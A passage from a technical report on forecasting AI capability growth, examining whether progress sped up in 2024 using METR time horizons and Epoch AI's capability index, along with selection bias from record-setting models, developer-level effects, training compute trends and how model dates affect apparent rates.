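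The best check is how well each trend predicts models that nobody had seen when the analyst chose the window. By spring 2025, METR had raised the possibility that growth had been faster since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a time horizon of 60 minutes on the new task suite. From there, doubling every seven months would have brought the time horizon to 2.4 hours by late November, and doubling every four months would have brought it to 4.7 hours. METR estimated 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours.

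The result favours the faster rate, and nobody could have picked the window to suit a model that didn't yet exist. But the starting score was uncertain too. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true time horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the seven-month trend would have reached 4.3 hours, well inside the range for Opus 4.5. Scoring both trends on several later models would reduce the influence of any one measurement.

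## Did AI progress speed up in 2024? Evidence from fitting curves

The best-documented candidate for a regime change is a speed-up in 2024. Most researchers who fitted curves to the ECI or METR's time horizons found that the rate of progress rose by between 40% and a little over 100%, and the faster pace continued with later models. The date and size of the change are uncertain, and part of it may come from how the two scales work.

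The answer makes a large difference to forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI could speed up AI research, uses METR's doubling time since 2023 instead of the longer one since 2019, so the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times (107 to 161 days since 2023 and 162 to 223 days since 2019) don't overlap, even though the period since 2019 includes the recent models too.

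### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a bend in the ECI using 149 AI models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet to the record scores, trying 5,000 possible meeting dates and leaving out the first and last tenth of the series. It kept the date that gave the smallest sum of squared gaps between the lines and the scores.

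| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

If five ECI points equal roughly one doubling of the time horizon, the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. The analysis found a smaller and later change in METR's own series, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

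The statistical support for the ECI bend is moderate. The bent line scored better on BIC, which penalises extra parameters, even with the bend's date counted as a parameter. The difference is equivalent to a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who initially gave a bend a 20% chance would now give it 59%. When Epoch AI refitted both lines to 2,000 random resamples of the records, the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of them.

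The published fit scores imply a test statistic of about 9. The 5% threshold for an unknown break date, described in the previous section, is between 8.7 and 9.7 when the search covers the middle 80% of a series, as it did here. This threshold is only a rough guide for a change of slope in 17 points, but it also suggests that the ECI series alone is borderline evidence of a break. The analysis also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve.

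### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, fitting eight curves to each of four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which AI models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. In each curve, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first model.

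| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new rate |
| Bent line | Two joined lines, if BIC prefers them to one | One change of rate, no jump |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | A very slowly rising rate |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A steadily rising rate |
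| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rising rate |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that grows by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It first fitted every curve to only the early models, up to January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the later scores. It then added the next model and repeated the process until the data ran out. Statisticians call this expanding-window validation. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. A longer period would have been a harder test of forecasting, but would have left fewer cutoffs with enough later data.

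The two separate lines predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Of the eight curves, only this one can reproduce both the jump that came with reasoning models and the faster rate. A bent line can change slope but can't jump to a new level, and a smooth curve can only steepen gradually, so both fit a jump poorly. The result held for four ways of preparing the data, which differed in which models they included and how they treated gaps between releases.

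The two lines also relied on information that a forecaster in June 2024 would not have had. There were no public reasoning models then to fit the second line to, and Epoch AI divided the models into two groups after seeing how the series turned out. The test therefore shows that the division describes the data well, but not that anyone could have used it to predict the speed-up.

The winner's lead on any one measure was also small. To see which curves came close, Epoch AI removed one model at a time and recalculated the ranking. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, so with 20 models or fewer, one trial was enough. Several upward-bending curves qualified, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't estimate the growth rate precisely.

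A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML. This may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have recently concentrated their reinforcement learning on other kinds of work, so the gains may not carry over. Alternatively, the curve-fitting test may have been too weak to detect a change, because WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

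The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers. This makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. The faster rate may not apply to work that is harder to check.

### Reasoning models and the date of the change

Epoch AI later refitted the two lines to the ECI scores available on 1 September 2026. The record among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At o1-mini's release, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gap equal to almost nine months of progress at the slower rate.

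This jump may explain why the estimated bend in the ECI came five months before the first reasoning models. A fitted line that can bend but not jump must start climbing early to reach the higher level. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. So a fitted line with no jump could bend in the spring even if the jump and the faster rate both began in September.

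But non-reasoning models also started to improve faster in 2024. Their record score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, and then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. GPT-4's score is uncertain by plus or minus four or five points, and splitting the series at Claude 3 Opus means choosing the date after seeing the scores. Even so, some of the speed-up probably began before reasoning models arrived.

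The grouping is also rough, because it counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The non-reasoning line therefore stops in February 2025, and the two groups overlap for less than six months. Developers made other changes to training around the same time, so the gap between the lines doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

### Whether METR's data favour one curve

In February 2026, Jonas Moss published a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. METR scores each AI model first and then fits a line to the scores. Moss estimated the difficulty of the tasks, the ability of the AI models and the trend in ability all at once. The reanalysis allows two tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty, and two AI models released on the same day to differ in ability.

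Moss compared four trend shapes: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. All four predicted results left out of the fitting about equally well. To show how far their forecasts diverge, the table lists the average date at which each curve reaches each of two 50% time horizons.

| Trend in ability | One working month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
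| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original study, replied that the main analysis had left out the earliest models in METR's data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa expected some of the four shapes to fit the earlier trend poorly, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best.

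Moss then refitted the curves to all the data, but the four shapes again fit about equally well. With the older models included, though, the data had a visible kink that a single smooth trend didn't fit well. Moss considered adding a bent line to the comparison but didn't because the calculations took too long.

A later commenter fitted the bent line and found a bend in early 2024. In the mix of bent and straight lines that predicted best, the bent line received 64% of the weight, which the commenter considered modest rather than clear support. The slope rose more than sevenfold at the bend, far more than in any other analysis, so the estimated slopes are less trustworthy than the date.

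Moss's result is weak evidence against a speed-up in 2024, because the main data set starts roughly where the kink is and none of the four shapes has a sharp bend. The result is better evidence about the period since then. At the end of 2025, METR's data couldn't show whether growth at the new rate was steady, still accelerating or about to slow.

### The plateau hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued for the last of these possibilities in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They first fitted a single S-curve to 15 record-setting models from METR's data, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and placed its midpoint, after which growth slows, far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed the midpoint on 6 June 2025, before the release of the latest models in their data.

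Their S-curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the S-curve. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon. A 10% error on GPT-5.1 Codex Max is 16 minutes, but a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose time horizon was about two seconds, is less than half a minute. The result therefore depends mostly on the last few models. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and the comparison used the same data as the fit.

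Results from 2026 count strongly against this curve. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its midpoint, which here is around June 2025. The best time horizons METR had measured by then were between 90 and 110 minutes, so the curve must level off at about three and a half hours. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. METR had switched to a new task suite by then, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but an increase of that size would explain only part of the difference.

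Ge and colleagues' main proposal, mentioned earlier, combines one S-curve for base ability with another for reasoning:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

The γ values set how much each part contributes. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several S-curves with staggered midpoints grows at a gradually falling exponential rate until the last midpoint and then levels off. A chart of the total could therefore look exponential until shortly before the plateau.

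This version is harder to test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and METR's chart ended in May. Its midpoint for reasoning is 6 June 2026. After that date, better reasoning could at most double the time horizon, and base ability could add only a little more because it is long past its own midpoint.

Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no later model had beaten it by 1 September. By then, Epoch AI's trend line had reached about 165, although the 90% interval for a new record-setter extended down to about 162. Twelve weeks without a new record isn't unusual either, since the record among reasoning models had twice stood for about 14 weeks or more. In the six months before June, the record had risen at about 15 points a year, close to its average since 2024.

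The scores up to September therefore neither support nor rule out a plateau that began in the summer. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which gives no sign of a plateau.

### Whether the scales could have created the bend

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all the AI models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. So another possibility is that time horizons can shoot up while models are crossing that range, even if their ability is improving at a steady pace.

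The new curve predicted held-out results better than METR's assumption did. It changed the estimates most for six AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and moved some of them outside METR's original 95% intervals. Since the best models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, the flat stretch is an obvious possible explanation for the speed-up.

Growth was faster once models were past the flat stretch, at 30 minutes, than while they were crossing it. If the flat stretch were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed again. On METR's original tasks, the best time horizon rose from 8.6 minutes in November 2023 to 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024, doubling every six months. It then rose to 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every four months. Opus 4.5's score is very uncertain, but ending the series at GPT-5.1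 Codex Max, released a few days earlier, still gives a doubling time of 5.4 months after o1.

Nguyen and Fithian also report a result that limits the objection. Their method gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's simpler assumption made little difference because each ability score depends on results from the whole task suite, and the flat stretch covers only part of it. The published series therefore bends in much the same way whether we read it as time horizons or as ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that it grew exponentially.

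But the ability scores still depend on the choice of tasks, an objection that also applies to the ECI. The easiest quarter of METR's suite consists mainly of single-step tasks, while most of the rest involve several steps. Small improvements on each step compound over a long task. If a task has ten steps, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing the whole task from 35% to 60%. So even if models improved steadily, their scores could start to climb faster once they had mastered the single-step tasks.

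The ECI may have a similar join between easier and harder tests. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. One critic calculated that these newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the ECI does have such a join, it and the time horizon may show a speed-up at about the same time because they share an artefact, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

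The ECI's formula is meant to correct for this by giving every benchmark its own slope, but the correction works only if scores on all benchmarks follow the same S-shape, which is doubtful. Two other findings are consistent with the objection. WeirdML, which is a single benchmark rather than a combination of easier and harder ones, showed no speed-up. When Kwa and colleagues left out METR's very short tasks, growth between 2023 and 2025 was only about 20% faster than growth since 2019.

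One way to tell whether the bend came from the scale or from faster AI progress is to look at developers whose models reached the same scores a year or so later. Their progress should appear to speed up at the same score if the scale caused the bend, or at about the same date if AI progress as a whole sped up. Waiting for later models would be a weaker test, because a scale stretched at the upper end would keep showing faster growth either way.

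Someone who only wants to predict the next ECI score or time horizon can use the faster rate either way, as long as the tests stay similar. The objection matters more to someone who treats the bend as a sign that the underlying technology is improving faster.

### How long a doubled rate takes to detect

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon their method would detect a future speed-up. They simulated 30 benchmarks that became harder at a constant rate and 600 AI models spread over ten years. The models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year, the real pace at the time, which is about 13 points on the present ECI scale. In the main example, the models' rate of improvement doubled at the start of 2027.

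Ho and colleagues gave each simulated model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated every model's ability from the remaining scores, as the ECI does, and fitted a bent line to the best models' abilities without specifying the date of the bend. They counted the speed-up as detected if the second slope was steeper than the first by more than a chosen factor.

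With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When all the models sped up, detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the speed-up made little difference, and the method detected a fourfold increase in the rate only slightly sooner than a doubling.

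In simulations with no speed-up, the method also gave false alarms 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if it never missed a real speed-up, an alarm would have a Bayes factor of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. A forecaster who had put the chance of a doubled rate at 20% would then raise it to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further study.

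A delay of two to three months is probably too optimistic for real data. The simulation has about 60 new models a year, all close to the trend line, with a typical scatter of 0.05 units, or just over one ECI point. Most real models score well below the best when they are released, and those from August 2025 alone ranged from 137 to 150 on the ECI. Only 13 reasoning models set an ECI record in the 21 months from September 2024. The published formula also adds noise only to models from before the speed-up. If the code did the same, the change would have been easier to see.

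Researchers took much longer to recognise the real speed-up. Kwa and colleagues first raised the possibility in March 2025, 11 months after the April 2024 bend, and Epoch AI's test of eight curves followed 13 months later.

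## Which models and developers count, and with what weight

Most published trend lines leave out most AI models. Epoch AI's search for a bend in the ECI, for instance, used only the 17 record-setting models out of 149, and METR usually fits record-setting models too. This suits forecasts of what the best available model will be able to do, and it excludes the many small, cheap models that weren't built to be the best. However, it includes a model that beats the record by a surprising margin and leaves out one that falls surprisingly short.

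### Keeping only the records

When a trend is fitted only to record-setting models, a model well above the trend enters the fit, but a disappointing one usually does not. It can then lower the trend only through the delay before the next record.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. Both were about two points below the trend for reasoning models, and neither beat June's record of 162.5. The fit Epoch AI published in September therefore excludes them and gives a rate of 14.2 points a year. Including them would have lowered the rate to 13.5.

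Leaving out the two July models did not harm the forecast in this case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about six points above the September trend line. But nobody could have known that in August, when those two models were the best evidence of a slowdown.

A fluke above the trend also takes longer to detect on a chart that shows only record-setting models. In the earlier worked example, an outlier reached eight hours when the trend predicted four. The next model was back on the trend, also at eight hours, but the chart would omit it because it only tied the record. The chart would not show that the outlier was a fluke until the 16-hour model, eight months after the outlier instead of four.

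Small scoring errors can also change which models are included. GPT-5 Pro set a record by scoring 0.3 points above GPT-5, although its 90% interval is 3.6 points wide.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose several equally good models each get a score with some random error. The highest score probably belongs to a model whose error was positive, so on average it overstates that model's ability. The expected bias is 0.56 standard errors with two models, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. If the standard error of a time horizon is half a doubling, the best of five equal models will appear to have a time horizon about 1.5 times its true value.

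This calculation assumes the errors are independent. An error common to all the models raises or lowers every score together and doesn't affect which model comes first.

If the number of contenders stays the same, every record has a similar bias, and the line moves up without getting steeper. But the number of contenders has grown. Between GPT-4's release and the end of 2023, only one model on Epoch AI's list came within five points of GPT-4's score. Between January and mid-August 2026, 15 models set a record or came within five points of the record.

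Choosing the highest-scoring model probably has only a small effect on the estimated growth rate. If the number of equal contenders rose from one to five over three years, the bias would add about 0.6 doublings to the time horizon, or 0.2 a year, compared with recent growth of about three doublings a year. But 0.6 doublings would be more than half of a one-doubling surprise. Retesting the winning model on new tasks would remove most of this bias, because the errors on those tasks would not have affected which model was chosen.

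### Four ways to prepare the same data

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to check that its 2026 finding of faster progress didn't depend on the record-only rule.

| Method | Data points | What it helps with | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Each model that beats all earlier ones | Leaves out models far from the frontier | Weak models disappear |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Keeps a disappointing flagship in the data | The analyst must decide which releases are main ones |
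| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated for every day | Counts the time spent waiting for a record | More frequent releases can look like faster progress |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line between each record and the next | Reduces the effect of release frequency | Has no value after the latest record |

The daily maximum rises in steps, so more frequent releases can make it rise faster even when the underlying technology doesn't. Suppose the technology improves at a steady 14 points a year. If developers release a record-setting model every six months, the best released model is on average three months behind the technology. If they switch to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a month, and the daily maximum gains an extra 2.9 points during the switch. Interpolation removes most of this effect by replacing the steps with slopes.

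For reasoning models, the change in how often records occur has been too small to matter much. The average gap between ECI records was 65 days up to October 2025 and 41 days from then until June 2026. The shorter gap would raise the staircase by only about half a point.

Daily data can also look more informative than they are, because 13 records become more than 600 daily values. When Epoch AI tested how stable its rankings were, it removed a continuous tenth of the daily data at a time, since removing a single day would have changed almost nothing. Its conclusions held with all four methods, so the record-only rule probably didn't create the speed-up. However, all four methods use the same underlying scores.

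### One shared rate and a level for each developer

None of these methods allows for lasting differences between developers. A simple model that does so gives each developer its own level but assumes that they all improve at the same rate:

score = developer's level + b × date + scatter

Pooling models from different developers can hide a pattern that is clear within each developer. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares scores on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark. The correlation is above 0.87 within individual developers but only 0.72 in the pooled data, because the developers' scores are at different levels.

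The shared rate fits the recent ECI scores of the two leading developers quite well. A line through Anthropic's successive best models from February 2025 to June 2026 rises by 15.4 points a year, and the same method gives 14.4 for OpenAI. Anthropic's line is about 3.4 points lower than OpenAI's on average, which is roughly three months of progress. This gap agrees with the view in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the leading developers were probably within a few months of each other.

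Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, each release one model a quarter. All three have doubled their models' time horizons every four months, which is 0.75 doublings a quarter. This quarter, their trend lines predict 8 hours for A, 5.7 hours for B and 2 hours for C. A's and B's models match their predictions exactly, but C's model reaches 11.3 hours, which is 2.5 doublings above C's trend line and half a doubling above A's model.

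C's surprise could be a mixture of a faster shared rate that began last quarter, a jump in C's own level, and scatter. To divide it up, the forecaster has to assume how large each of these usually is. Let the typical change in the shared rate be a sixth of a doubling per quarter, which is close to the drift suggested earlier by METR's past doubling times. Let a developer's typical jump be one doubling and the typical scatter half a doubling. If the forecaster knows the old lines exactly, the best estimate is

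change in shared rate = R × (sum of the three surprises) / (3R + J + S)

where R, J and S are the squares of the three typical sizes, here 1/36, 1 and 1/4. The three surprises are 2.5, 0 and 0, so the shared rate rises by 0.05 doublings a quarter. Of the 2.5 doublings, about 1.96 go to C's level, 0.49 to scatter and only 0.05 to the shared rate.

The table compares this with simpler approaches that use the same typical sizes.

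| Data and assumptions | Rise in rate (doublings a quarter) | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| C's models only, no jumps allowed | 0.25 | 3.00 months |
| All three developers, no jumps allowed | 0.21 | 3.13 months |
| All three developers, jumps allowed | 0.05 | 3.74 months |
| Record-setting models only, no jumps allowed | 0.05 | 3.75 months |

The record-only rule gives nearly the same answer as the full model because it counts only the half-doubling by which C passed A and leaves out the two doublings C needed to catch up. A lagging developer can often catch up by adopting methods its rivals already use, but it can't overtake them that way, so the half-doubling is better evidence about the whole field.

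If all three developers had landed 2.5 doublings high, the formula would raise the shared rate by 0.16, three times as much. Even that is probably too little, because the formula treats three large jumps in the same quarter as a coincidence. The changepoint method described earlier would compare that explanation with the possibility that a single shared change caused all three.

The choice of series can determine whether a model looks surprising, as with Claude Opus 4.6. On the ECI, it scored 5.0 points more than Opus 4.5 had ten weeks earlier, when the usual rate would have added 2.8. But it missed the standing record by 0.1 points, so a chart of only record scores would leave it out. On METR's chart, the same model's result surprised Cotra and prompted a revised forecast. Catching up with other developers explains less of that result, since in January Anthropic already had the longest time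 horizon that METR had measured.

A developer's level can also depend on the type of task. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) measures how far each developer's best model is above or below expectation in each category, given its overall strength. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. A developer can therefore match its rivals on a broad index but lead them on a suite of software tasks.

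### Related models and missing models

Several points on a chart can come from one underlying model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149.

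Such similar losses suggest that each group shares a pretrained model or uses very similar ones. If that pretrained model was unusually good for its date, all the models built on it will tend to land above the trend. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, n models provide about as much information about the average level as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Three models with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.5. They still provide some information about the rate, because the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much developers can gain after pretraining.

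An analyst can keep one model per family, or give each family its own level, as with developers. Accounting for families matters most when a forecaster is waiting for a second model to confirm a surprise. A high score from a model in the same family might reflect the same peculiarity, so a high score from another developer's model is much better evidence that the whole field has sped up.

Other models are missing from the chart. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, though it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.5, had set an ECI record in April.

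Leaving a model out changes a chart of records only if that model would have set a record. The next model METR tests can then look like a larger jump than it was. If METR chose models at random, such gaps would make the trend less precise without biasing it. But the models that raise the most concern about autonomy are probably also those with the longest time horizons, so some upward bias is possible.

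### One company or the whole field

The field's record-setting models are the right series for planning around the most capable model anyone might release next year. Anthropic's own series is a better guide to its next model. The rate of progress shared across developers is the best evidence on whether AI development as a whole has sped up.

A chart of records can represent some developers more than others. OpenAI set ten of the 13 ECI records by reasoning models up to June 2026, Google DeepMind set two and Anthropic set one, so the published trend for the field is largely OpenAI's.

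The record score can also start rising faster without any developer speeding up. Suppose one developer gains 10 points a year, and another starts five points behind but gains 15. The first holds the record for a year, then the second overtakes it, and the record starts rising by 15 points a year instead of 10. The faster rate lasts as long as the second developer keeps up its pace.

Todd found a similar effect in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. If Anthropic could grow that fast only by taking customers from OpenAI, its growth should slow as it runs out of customers to take. Todd likewise suggested that Anthropic's benchmark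 scores might show only that it had caught up.

Developers may have different rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a statistical model that can give each contributor of AI models its own slope as well as its own level. But most developers have released too few comparable models to estimate their separate rates precisely. A reasonable compromise is to let the rates differ but pull each one towards the shared average, more strongly when a developer has few models.

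### Two Go programs and the growth of training compute

The history of training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) shows how much one or two record-setting models can distort a trend. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI had selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time.

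Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, in October 2017. That is 18.2 doublings in about 61 months, so these two endpoints alone give a doubling time of 3.3 months. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much compute, the same calculation would give 4.1 months.

The trend did not last. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have grown roughly 600-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 in 2020. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 estimate by Lyzhov that GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled. AlphaGo Zero therefore made growth look too fast when it was the last model in the trend and too slow when it was the first.

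Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2012. When they used roughly the same period as OpenAI, up to December 2017, they got 3.7 months, so most of the difference from OpenAI's figure came from the period covered rather than the larger number of systems.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" offers two explanations. A single trend might have slowed after 2017. Or a few large companies might have started a separate series of very large models in late 2015, trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones, and OpenAI had mixed the two series. The paper favors the second explanation, in which the training compute of ordinary models kept doubling every five or six months throughout. In this report's terms, that would be a level shift for some developers and not a change in everybody's rate.

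One objection to that division is that they made it after seeing the data. They picked out the very large models by eye, then chose a numerical threshold to match. Moving the threshold changed the doubling times only slightly, which weakens the objection, but they said they were not confident in the distinction.

Sevilla and colleagues excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master only in a separate check on record-setting models, so those exclusions don't explain the 5.7 months. Excluding the two Go programs raised the number of record-setters between 2016 and 2022 from seven to nine, because later models no longer had to beat them. The paper's table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the Go programs and 7.5 without, although its text describes the first figure as about a year. They advise against fitting trends to records in general, because outliers are likely to dominate the records.

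Epoch AI also left out both programs in a later analysis, arguing that they were untypical because most of their compute went into simulating games. The trend still slowed without them once the largest training runs passed about 10²² operations. When Epoch AI included them, the best-fitting trend had a sudden slowdown around 2018, followed by growth of 3.3-fold a year. Including them made growth look faster before their release and slower after it.

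The compute figure may also be wrong, or at least not comparable with the others. OpenAI's numbers imply that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, but a data table from Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, over 200 times fewer. The lower number, which may leave out the simulated games, would give a doubling time of 5.9 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, close to what Sevilla and colleagues found over the longer period.

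Current estimates are also much closer to theirs than to OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The trend covers models that were among the five largest, so one enormous training run can't exclude all later models from the data. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that using the top 10 or 15 instead did not significantly change the slope.

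The largest training runs don't always produce the most capable models. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Some of those models scored well above Grok 4 on the ECI.

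## Dating a model by announcement, release or end of training

METR and Epoch AI both date a model by its public release. The developer has usually had the model for weeks or months by then, so an analyst could reasonably pick an earlier date. This choice can change the apparent rate of progress even if the scores don't change. If a model scores 8 index points more than one released two months earlier, the rate is 48 points a year. If dating them another way puts them three months apart, the rate is 32 points a year.

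### Six possible dates

| Date | Question it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | How fast is pretraining research moving? | Leaves out gains from reinforcement learning |
| End of all training | What can the developer build, and how fast is research as a whole moving? | Developers rarely publish it |
| First internal use | What could the model do inside the company? | Developers rarely publish it |
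| Announcement | What did outsiders know was possible? | The developer may later release a different model |
| Public release | What can the public use? | Depends on commercial, safety and government decisions |
| Evaluation | What had testers measured by a given day? | Depends on how soon testers get to the model |

The end of pretraining is a suitable date for comparing pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan explains, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It is a poor date for comparing finished models' scores. If OpenAI built GPT-4o and o3 on the same pretrained model, both would have the same date despite o3's 22-point lead on the AECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that lead to reinforcement learning. A better pretrained model also doesn't always score higher. According to the figures oaoage reports, GPT-4.5 had a lower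 loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

The end of all training most closely reflects what a developer can build at the time, but it seldom falls on a single day. Developers keep adjusting a model until release, and outside testers often receive several successive versions, called checkpoints. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before release.

For some risks, the relevant date is when staff start using the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that an unreleased model could be stolen or misused by employees. A model can also start to speed up its developer's research once staff are using it.

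Evaluation dates help check what a forecaster could have known, but they partly reflect the testers' workload. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and publishes the result only once the model is public. It added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release and Gemini 3 Pro 11 weeks after release.

### Constant lags and changing lags

Switching between release dates and end-of-training dates changes the slope of a trend only if the lag between them varies. If every model comes out exactly four months after its training ends, the switch shifts every point by four months and leaves the slope the same.

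In the invented series below, a developer finishes training a model every three months, and each model scores 4 points more than the one before. The last three columns give the release month under different lags.

| Training ends (month) | Score | Lag always 4 months | Lag shrinks from 6 to 2 | Lag grows from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 144 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 148 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
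| 9 | 152 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| 12 | 156 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| **Apparent rate (points a year)** | | **16** | **24** | **12** |

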